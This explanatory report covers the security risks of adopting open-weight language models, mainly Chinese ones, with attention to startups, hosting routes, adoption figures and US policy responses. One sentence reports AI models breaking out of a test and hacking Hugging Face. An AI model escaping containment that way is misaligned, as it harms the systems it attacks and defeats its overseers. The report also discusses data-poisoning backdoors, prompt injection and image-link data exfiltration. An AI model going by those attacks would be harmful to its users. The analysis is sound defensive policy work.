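# Security risks of adopting open-weight language models whose training and behaviour are poorly known

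## Open-weight models and their spread among startups

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, but usually withholds the training data and the full training code. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1. Startups and larger firms have since built products on R1 and its many successors, mostly because these models are cheap and firms can adapt them to their own work.

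A firm that adopts an open-weight model can measure how well the model does its job, but usually cannot find out what text it learned from or which earlier models were used to build it. The firm also has no sure way of telling whether the model behaves differently in untested situations. Specialists disagree about how dangerous this is. Most of the disagreement concerns Chinese models, since Chinese developers now publish most of the strongest open-weight models. But American developers withhold training data too, and customers of closed models, which run only through services the developer controls or licenses, see neither the data nor the weights.

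### What weights are and how a developer makes them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The calculation consists largely of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Kimi K2, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are used to produce any one token. The weights file contains only numbers, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them what the model will do in a given case, as she could with ordinary source code.

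Training sets the values of a model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a program measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. According to Luong, the Chinese technology group Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens. Nobody, including the developer's staff, reads that much text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful requests.

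Those habits come from further training. Fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a scoring procedure rates each attempt. The scoring procedure might be a test that checks whether code runs, or a second model that imitates human preferences. The training program then adjusts the weights to make highly rated attempts more likely. R1 and other reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their skill from this stage.

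All the training stages adjust the same weights. A company that downloads the finished weights gets the coding skill, the refusals and any political slant together, with no label showing which document or stage produced each.

Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further. The original is then called the base model, and the result is a derivative. A developer can instead train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. DeepSeek did this with R1, using its reasoning to train a set of smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights.

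Journalists and companies often call every downloadable model "open source". Luong keeps that term for models whose developers release the code, training data and weights, and notes that most models described as open are only open-weight. Vasquez (2025), in *DeepSeek has given open-source AI a big lift*, called both DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama open source, but pointed out that neither company had released its training data. The difference matters greatly for security, because outsiders who have the data and code can search for suspicious material and, if they have the money, repeat the training. Those who have only the weights are limited to running the model, probing it and studying the weights themselves.

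That is still more than customers of a closed model can do, since they can only send requests and read the replies. The closed model's developer can also change what runs behind the service at any time. A downloaded file stays the same, and a business can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions, as the news agency IANS noted in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

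### Three ways to use a model, and who sees the data

A company can use an open-weight model in three ways, which differ in whose computers run the model and therefore in who can read its inputs and outputs.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who can see prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another) | The developer, on its own or rented servers | The developer, and any authority with legal power over it |
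| A third-party host, such as a cloud provider | The host | The host, within its contract and the law where it operates |
| Self-hosting | The company, on servers it owns or rents | The company; on rented servers, the provider may have technical means of access |

According to Vasquez, DeepSeek's first customers could use a paid API that ran on a DeepSeek server or download free copies from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. The early alarm did not distinguish between these options. In the days after the release, the governor of Texas banned state employees from using DeepSeek, and security officials spoke of data leaking to China, which is a real concern for people who type into DeepSeek's app. But Andrew Stiefel of the software security company Endor Labs told Vasquez that there was little evidence of any data reaching the Chinese government when a company hosts R1 itself.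 IANS reports that even the congressional committees most critical of these models found that running them in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

Moving a model to another server does not change its weights, though. A model that writes careless code or gives slanted answers on some subject will do so in Virginia as readily as in Hangzhou. A fair part of the confusion in public debate comes from people who assume that resolving concerns about data also resolves concerns about behaviour, or the reverse.

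### R1 and the price of a capable model

Open-weight models existed before DeepSeek's R1. Meta had been releasing its Llama models since 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen series was well under way. R1 stood out because it came close to the best American systems even though US export controls kept the most advanced chips from China. Investors had valued the American companies, and their chip supplier Nvidia, on the assumption that such ability required enormous spending. *Beyond DeepSeek*, an analysis from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the shock gave Nvidia the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

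R1 appealed to startups because it could lower their bills. A firm that sells an AI product pays for tokens every time a customer uses it, so the model's price limits how low the firm can set its own. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model most often compared with R1, cost $26.25 per million tokens by Luong's measure, which weights input and output prices three to one. Vasquez wrote that R1 had drastically cut costs for businesses with no loss in performance. This was generous about R1's performance, but it reflected the general enthusiasm at the time. The licence also mattered. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which provides the software as is and frees its maker from liability. The licence also let any hosting company sell access to R1 without asking DeepSeek, and hosts that sell the same model compete mostly on price.

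Other Chinese developers followed with strong open releases, including some that had changed their position on openness. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models before the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, an account of the Stanford analysis. By January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one widely used index of model ability. Luong gives blended prices of $1.20 per million tokens for Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 for GPT-5.2.

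### What the adoption figures count

In November 2026 two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which argues for reducing American dependence on Chinese models. It has become the usual source for the extent of that dependence, although its first finding is that much of the use of these models is hard to track.

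The best-known figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many different models and bills for them. Uren (2026) reports in the security publication Lawfare that in August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens in American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure covers only one service and leaves out companies that run weights on their own machines, which is why the committees warn that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. But it also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. People who use a service built for switching between models are probably keener than most on cheap ones, and counting tokens gives one firm with a heavy overnight job more weight than hundreds of light users. The figure could be too low or too high for American business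 as a whole, and nobody has the data to say which.

eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* applies the same percentage to Chinese models and business customers, whereas Uren's figure covers open-weight models from any country and American requests in general. Both statements could be true, but one may well be a loose restatement of the other. It is clearer that Chinese models' share has grown than how large it now is. In 2025, according to figures from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Chinese open models reached 30 percent of usage only in their best weeks.

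Downloads are a second measure. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to a summary of the committees' report, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The Stanford researchers had found 17.1 percent for Chinese developers on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8 percent for American ones. If the two counts use the same method, the Chinese share has more than doubled. Download counts don't reliably measure use in products, however. They can be too high because students and researchers download models they never deploy, and automated systems download the same file again each time they restart. They can also be too low because a company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers. The repository's users live all over the world, so the 41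 percent figure does not measure American use.

Website visits give almost the opposite picture, with American services taking about 93 percent of worldwide visits to large language model sites in August 2025 (RAND, 2026). This measure only counts people opening a chat page, so it misses Chinese models used inside other products, such as when a traveller talks to an American company's assistant that runs on Chinese weights. Large firms still seemed to be testing open-weight models more than deploying them in August 2026. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found them "far from the norm" in corporate AI outside some niches. The chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC told Kulp that clients talked about them constantly but that he did not see them in use at scale.

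Price comparisons need the same care. Uren, citing the committees' report, says American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones through an API. Axios, in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), put the gap at up to 50 times. Luong's two models with equal scores differ in price by a factor of four. The larger figures are upper limits, presumably from comparing an expensive flagship with a cheap small model, and a buyer who needs a given level of quality should expect a gap closer to four times. Price per token is also an imperfect guide to the cost of a finished task, because some models use far more tokens than others to reach the same answer. None of these figures covers self-hosting, whose cost the committees did not evaluate. A company that rents its own servers pays for them even when they are idle, so a startup with few users may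 save nothing by leaving the API.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The committees took documents and briefings from three companies, and these cases show more about actual use than the percentages do.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US service provider's infrastructure. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, fine-tuned by Airbnb, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The company told House committees that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility" by comparison. Its chief executive had earlier called Qwen fast and cheap, as Jones noted in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek would have appeared in their invoices.

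DoorDash, the food delivery company, had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and had deployed 25 Chinese model families. A family is a group of models that a developer releases under one name in several sizes and versions. DoorDash counted a family only if computing and serving it had cost at least $5,000. At the price Luong gives for Kimi K2.5, that sum would buy about four billion tokens, far more than casual testing would use, though a single large experiment could use that many. The count therefore shows how freely the company's engineers try models, and some of the 25 families may not be used in its services for customers. Press coverage gives little detail about what the models do at DoorDash. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists taking inventory among the three companies' uses, which probably refers to DoorDash.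 The company told the committees that it treats the models' output as untrusted and could replace most of the models quickly.

Anysphere, by contrast, built a Chinese model into a product it sells. The company makes Cursor, a tool that writes and edits software. In March 2026 it released a coding model under its own name, Composer 2, made by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. The public learned of the Chinese base only after an outside developer identified it. Anysphere was a startup until August 2026, when SpaceX completed its purchase of the company at an implied value of $60 billion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor now plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of what it calls geopolitical risk, but that there is no decision or timetable yet.

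### What is known about early-stage startups

None of the three companies is a typical startup. Airbnb and DoorDash are large public companies with security departments, and Anysphere was well funded long before SpaceX became involved. The committees write that firms "from Silicon Valley startups to Fortune 500 companies" are adopting Chinese models, but they give no separate count for small firms.

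The figure usually cited for the use of Chinese open models is 80 percent, but the evidence for it is weak. Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion article by staff of Andreessen Horowitz, attributes it to Martin Casado, a partner in the firm, who estimates that 80 percent of developers worldwide who use open-source AI tools are building with Chinese models. The article gives no sample or method. eWeek attributes the figure to research that "found" it. The headline of a later Geeky Gadgets article, *Why 80% of U.S. Startups Are Quietly Switching to Chinese AI Models*, applies it to American startups in general, although the text restricts it to startups that rely on open-source AI.

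Dropping that restriction changes the result considerably. If one startup in four builds on open models, Casado's 80 percent would put Chinese models in one startup in five. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of startups that build on open models, and it surely differs between companies that sell coding tools and those that add a chatbot to a booking page. A venture capitalist sees the technical plans of many young companies, so the estimate deserves some weight as an informed impression of which open models they prefer. But it comes from an investor whose firm was arguing in the same article for American support of open-source AI.

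Individual cases show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to lawyers, built its first in-house model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, as Global Times reported in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in promoting such stories, but it cites Harvey's own account of the model. According to an August 2026 Hugging Face report that the newspaper also cites, some of the largest American open models released that year were built on Chinese models or used material from Chinese laboratories. The report's example is Inkling, from Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. A startup that picks an American open-weight model to avoid a Chinese one may therefore still be relying on some Chinese work.

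Many startups use open-weight models, and those that do probably choose Chinese ones more often than not. Any exact percentage for startups as a group is a guess.

### Why speed makes assessment harder

Developers replace their models every few months. Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on Luong's index in January 2026, and by March Anysphere had built a product on it. In July Moonshot released K3, a much stronger model, and Harvey has since built on that one. A security review that takes three months is likely to describe a version that the company is about to drop. Open weights let a company keep the version it has tested indefinitely, but few startups will do so for long, because they would give up the better and cheaper model that their competitors have just installed.

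Developers release derivatives of open-weight models faster than new originals. Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models alone, and according to the Stanford analysis, 63 percent of newly fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base. Further training changes the weights, so testing the original gives a startup only indirect evidence about the derivative it downloaded, perhaps from a stranger's account. A derivative's name may not reveal its base model. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding, in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. People who looked at its configuration files found that it was based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

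A company that adopts free weights under an "as is" licence has to check the model itself, because the developer will not. "When you're using open source the responsibility is on you," the head of the security company 7AI told Vasquez. A bank has staff whose job is to test models before they are used on real accounts, but engineers at a ten-person startup read the benchmark scores, try the model on their own product for an afternoon or a week, and ship it. Such a trial shows whether the model is useful, but it is unlikely to uncover behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

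When a startup builds on an open-weight model, its customers also rely on that model, often without knowing it. A programmer who chose Anysphere's Composer 2 in the spring of 2026, for example, also got the results of Moonshot's training. If that programmer's employer sells software too, its buyers are one step further removed and have no contract with anyone who has seen the training data. Reuters, in *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*, reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use.

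## The case that models from opaque developers endanger their adopters

In their November 2026 report, the chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese AI models to the cheap Chinese network equipment that American carriers once bought and Congress later spent billions to have removed. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, sees the same pattern. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026), by a former State Department adviser on relations with China, had set out much of the technical case that April.

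### How the argument runs

The argument starts with Chinese law. Fedasiuk quotes the National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". A Chinese developer may therefore have to break its promises to customers if the state asks.

The next claim is that training can shape a model's behaviour in ways a buyer cannot see. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner write that a company that brings in a model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it". Nobody disputes the mild form of this claim, because all of a model's behaviour comes from training. The stronger form concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the model receives a particular input. Fedasiuk cites research in which 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion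 weights. Such a model can pass the leading safety benchmarks, because they are unlikely to contain the input that triggers the backdoor.

Derivatives then spread the behaviour under other names. The chairmen write that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The renaming, at least, is well documented, as with Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0. The eventual users may also include people who would never have chosen the model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official, points out that code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor.

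Low prices lead organisations to adopt these models before anyone has checked them. Montgomery told Smalley that companies and utilities, "driven by bottom line resource decisions", will as always ignore security for a lower initial cost. A startup might assume that its cloud provider has tested the model. Microsoft said it had tested R1 before hosting it, but according to Just Security no other major provider has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the assessment to the customer.

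By the time someone discovers a problem, the model is part of many products, and the chairmen say replacing it can take months of work.

The legal and technical parts of this argument show that a Chinese developer could plant something harmful and that a buyer would probably miss it, but not that any developer has done so. Fedasiuk calls the danger "not a theoretical problem" and cites the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. But anyone can upload to Hugging Face, and scanners of this kind mostly look for code that might run when someone opens the file. Such code is a real hazard for a careless engineer, but its presence is poor evidence of what a large laboratory has trained into its weights.

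Fedasiuk also says that models are hard to audit because of the technology, not because of China. An engineer can't find a backdoor in an American model by reading its weights either. The argument is about Chinese models in particular because of what the Chinese state might want and what it can compel.

### What Chinese law could achieve before and after release

Before a model's release, officials could order its developer to add material to the training data or to reward certain behaviour. Beijing already does something similar openly for political speech. It requires models to censor output that it considers a threat to "social stability", and Just Security notes that even a locally hosted Chinese model may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre. These censorship rules, however, are public and apply to all developers, and a user can see their effect by asking the model about Tiananmen. A secret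 order to make a model write sabotaged code would require several engineers to keep quiet, and its discovery could ruin the company's business abroad. Neither Fedasiuk nor Just Security cites a case of such an order, though an outsider would be unlikely to hear of one.

After release, the law matters most for companies that use the developer's own service. Each API request carries the user's question, background material and often the earlier conversation. A request to DeepSeek's V3 can contain 100,000 words, according to Fedasiuk, and a startup that builds an internal coding assistant on the service sends pieces of its own code with each one. The developer holds that data and would have to hand it over if the authorities demanded it.

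Self-hosting removes that exposure, but the state could still demand that the developer share what it knows about the model, such as a weakness its staff had found or the trigger for a backdoor, if one existed. The state could also demand changes to the next version. Most startups upgrade within months, and each upgrade exposes them to any changes the developer has been forced to make since the last one.

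Moolenaar blurred this difference when the investigation began. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, he said that Chinese companies could turn over data "they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere". Airbnb does not run its Qwen models on Alibaba's servers, so it is hard to see how Alibaba would collect its data.

American companies must also hand over customers' data when a court or agency lawfully orders it, which might reasonably worry a startup in Berlin. Those who hold the chairmen's view would answer that an American company can challenge such an order in an independent court, and that the United States is an ally of Germany. Both are fair points about law and politics, but neither makes an American model easier to inspect.

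### How far the Huawei comparison holds

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications gear, posed a direct threat to American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner describe a similar pattern with DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies were using its cheap drones before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

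The comparison between rural carriers and startups describes buyers' behaviour well. A rural carrier with a small budget resembles a startup that pays for every token, and neither employs people who could examine the product properly. In both cases officials gave early warnings that buyers could ignore without penalty.

The comparison with network equipment works much less well for control. The equipment's maker keeps supplying software updates, so the carrier has to go on trusting it for as long as the equipment runs. A bad update could make a harmless switch harmful overnight. The developer of a model cannot change weights that have already been downloaded, so any hidden fault was there on the day of the download, and what a company learns by testing the file remains true of that file. A model also receives only what its adopter sends it, whereas network equipment carries the traffic of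 everyone nearby.

Just Security offers a closer precedent. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it performed, because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and the software had privileged access to users' systems. Chinese developers are in much the same legal position. Model weights on an adopter's own server have no such access by themselves, but the adopter can grant it by building an agent, a model connected to tools that let it act. An agent that can read a firm's email and run code on its machines could do damage fairly close to what antivirus software could do.

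The chairmen are right that models are harder to trace than equipment. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a derivative model can run on any server under any name.

Models should usually be easier to remove. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models quickly, whereas the chairmen speak of months, and both may be right. A company that sends ordinary requests to a model can switch to another in a day, then spend a few weeks finding out which prompts no longer work. Anysphere trained its own product on top of Kimi K2.5 and would have to repeat that training on a different base. Neither company would have to replace equipment on towers, so the $5 billion is no guide to the cost of replacing models.

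### National dependence

The chairmen's report groups the danger to adopters with national dependence and attackers' use of the same models. These three dangers harm different people and call for different remedies.

The argument that adopting these models creates national dependence rests partly on Chinese official sources. According to the chairmen, China's State Council wants the country's open-source AI to gain "international influence", and scholars at a state academy have written about pairing cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing help to cover developers' heavy losses. Montgomery calls this the "traditional Chinese model of state policy and capital" and says it is used to drive competitors out of business.

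Developers can tighten their terms once customers depend on the product. Just Security reports that the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to reach a "separate agreement" with Moonshot before commercial use. That clause may not affect a startup that self-hosts K3 for its own product, but it will affect the startup's hosting provider.

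It is less clear how much of this is a deliberate state plan. The Stanford HAI analysis found a wide range of Chinese developers with different commercial strategies, whose long-term success was uncertain. A product director at Zhipu (now Z.ai) gave an ordinary business reason for openness, saying the company had to be open "right now for people to use our models" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

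In October 2026, however, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, with possible limits on "world-leading" language models, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. A government that wanted foreigners to depend on Chinese models might be expected to keep the weights available, although it could also have decided that foreigners already depended on them enough.

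For a single startup, depending on a Chinese model is mostly a supply problem. The startup keeps the weights it has, but it may not get later versions or may have to pay for them. A startup that relies on OpenAI faces the same risk. Refusing the Chinese model would spare the startup this problem but do almost nothing for the country's position.

### Attackers' use of the same models

According to the chairmen, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. The chairmen add that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work, and that removing its safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

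Attackers already use Chinese models. The chairmen cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese-made security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Ding and Anderson report that in October researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Google's threat analysts had earlier found malware that uses Qwen models to generate new code during a break-in.

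These are the most concrete harms that proponents of this view describe, but they are not a reason to avoid adopting the models. An attacker can download the weights whether or not any American company uses them, and the Korean banks would have been no safer if every startup in Seoul had avoided DeepSeek. American open-weight models raise the same problem, since their developers cannot recall them or stop others from removing the safeguards, but Fedasiuk argues that the Chinese models have weaker safeguards to begin with.

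Defenders use these models too. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, as Uren recounts. Some Chinese developers have meanwhile become more careful. Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

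### The DeepSeek order and the proposed bans

The US government has acted on the chairmen's view mainly in its own systems. On 24 July 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. The department did not publish the order until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order does not stop private businesses from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

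Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains the procedure. A council drawn from several agencies investigates a supplier and can recommend that the government exclude it. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and can appeal to a federal court within 60 days of an order. The law is not specific to China, and the first order under it, in September 2025, excluded a Swiss company. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence have also issued orders against DeepSeek, without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require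 Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

Most of Mullin's published reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. The company stores data in China, collects personal details and receives whatever officials type in. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of these privacy concerns could also apply to American models. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order also states that the models themselves may contain malware, but the research it cites found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those vulnerabilities are not evidence about the weights. The council does not publish its recommendations, so the government may have better evidence than it has shown.

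The order nevertheless applies to more than the app. Agencies must also remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which could easily include a version of R1 that a startup has fine-tuned and runs on an American server. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), the usual contract clauses require contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used such a product on a government contract, and to report any they find within three business days. A startup that sells to a federal contractor therefore needs to know which models its own was built from, even if it doesn't believe they are dangerous.

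Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to extend the federal ban from DeepSeek to Chinese-developed models generally, including in contract work, and to remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. Their other recommendations include a programme to build American open-weight models and an AI bill of materials, which would list the models, data and software in a product and their origins.

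Fedasiuk and Just Security both oppose a general ban, although they share much of the chairmen's alarm. Dozens of sites carry copies of the weights, and no law can remove the copies companies have already downloaded. A ban broad enough to work would also cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no link to Chinese security services. Fedasiuk would have AI services disclose where they process users' data, and would set minimum safety scores for models on American clouds. Just Security proposes that the government first test the models publicly, then restrict particular developers or uses based on the results.

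So far the US government has mostly threatened the developers rather than acted against them. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", as was the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Zhipu was already on that list. In August Just Security was still urging Bessent to carry out the threat. In September three federal agencies named six Chinese companies in a warning about distillation. Sanctions over copying might slow the development of new Chinese models, but they would not reduce the risk to startups from the models they already use.

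### The shortage of concrete harms to adopters

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the committees' report "a bit handwavy" about the risks for companies that use these models. The report's main finding on the subject is that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren supposes that this is true of any AI system, and says companies should allow for it regardless of where a model was made.

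In the spring, Moolenaar said that the models used by Airbnb and Anysphere "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The finding, which followed seven months of documents and briefings, is less definite and concerns what tests might miss. The best public evidence of danger to adopters comes from tests of released models. For example, some Chinese models were easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material they read.

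The chairmen can partly answer this. They received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so they may know of cases they cannot describe. A well-made backdoor would also leave adopters with nothing to report. But a company cannot act on evidence it is not allowed to see, and the possibility of an undetected fault counts against every model whose training is secret, including American ones.

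The chairmen ask for less than their language suggests. In a July letter to DoorDash, released by the House Homeland Security Committee, they accepted that companies choose these models for practical reasons, including lower costs and less reliance on a few suppliers. They called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". Under that standard, a model that summarises support calls would face quite different requirements from one that helps run a power grid.

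## The case that a self-hosted model is an ordinary software component

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that the safety of a Chinese model depends on "who owns and operates" the server it runs on, not on who made it, Semafor reports. Some engineers hold a broader version of this view and regard weights on a company's own server as another software component, like a database program or a code library that strangers wrote and gave away. Companies already run many such components. They check where each one came from, limit what it can access and replace it when it causes trouble, but they rarely ask about the author's nationality.

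### What a weights file can do by itself

A weights file does nothing until another program, called serving software, loads it into memory and does the arithmetic that produces the model's replies. No step of that arithmetic can open a network connection or read a customer database. Only the serving software and the programs around it can, and the adopting company chooses those. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, says that open models on hardware the user owns "do not send anything anywhere".

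A startup can check much of this in an afternoon. If an engineer blocks all outgoing connections from the server and the model still answers, it does not need contact with the developer to do so. The firewall will also log any program that tries to connect.

Some programs used to run a self-hosted model may well try to send data outside the company. vLLM, one of the most widely used serving programs, reports anonymous usage statistics to its maintainers unless the user turns this off. A chat page that displays images can leak the conversation itself. If the model writes an image link with part of the conversation in the web address, the user's browser sends that text to whoever runs the site when it requests the image. An agent with web access could send data more directly. In each case the company's own setup allows the transfer and the company can block it, which is why TechRepublic's *Silicon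 Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to document whether prompts, outputs or usage data leave their systems.

A company running a downloaded model can keep using it because nobody can alter or recall its copy, whereas a government can make the vendor of a closed model withdraw it. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026), citing CNBC, reported in July that an export restriction had forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks. This presumably meant the release of certain models, not all the company's work. Anthropic was then allowed to offer its Mythos 5 model to particular federal agencies and companies, and OpenAI scaled back the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

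Because nobody can change a self-hosted model file remotely, nobody can fix its flaws remotely either. When the maintainers of a code library find a flaw, they publish a patch that may change only three lines. Model developers can seldom make such a precise fix. Instead, they release a new version, which may behave differently in many other ways. Every adopter then has to install it and test again, and some never will.

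Open weights also let outsiders study a model without asking anyone's permission. A researcher can send a downloaded model a million prompts, record its internal calculations and publish the results. Researchers studying a closed model depend on the vendor's service and terms of use, and the vendor may change the model before anyone repeats the work.

Closed vendors also hide their training data, so anyone who rejects Qwen because nobody outside Alibaba has seen its data has the same reason to reject GPT or Claude. This is a strong reply to people who treat secrecy as a Chinese habit. The two choices still differ, because the customer of an American vendor has a contract it can enforce in court, whereas a startup that downloads R1 has a licence that excludes liability. The contract may bring compensation after something goes wrong, but it gives the customer no information about what the training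 put into the model.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

This side's largest show of support came in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models and reports spread that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues against prohibiting open weights. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike and Arcee AI, an American startup that trains open-weight models. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 names, including Google, OpenAI, DoorDash and SpaceX, which was about to complete its purchase of Anysphere.

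The signatories make a security argument as well as a commercial one. They write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Open weights, they argue, let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The signatories compare this to open-source software, which they say showed "that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". However, they concede to the House committees' chairmen that modified versions of released weights are hard to trace.

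The comparison with open-source software is only partly sound. Someone reviewing Linux can read the line that opens a connection and look up who added it and when, but weights offer no equivalent. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, warns in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that an open-weight model "is not necessarily an auditable model", since the weights do not show which data the developer filtered out or an attacker poisoned. The letter does not mention that developers withhold this data. It also does not mention China, although a Chinese model prompted it. Many of its signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from cheap models. The letter defends open weights as a category, so it does not help a startup choose between Qwen and an American open-weight model.

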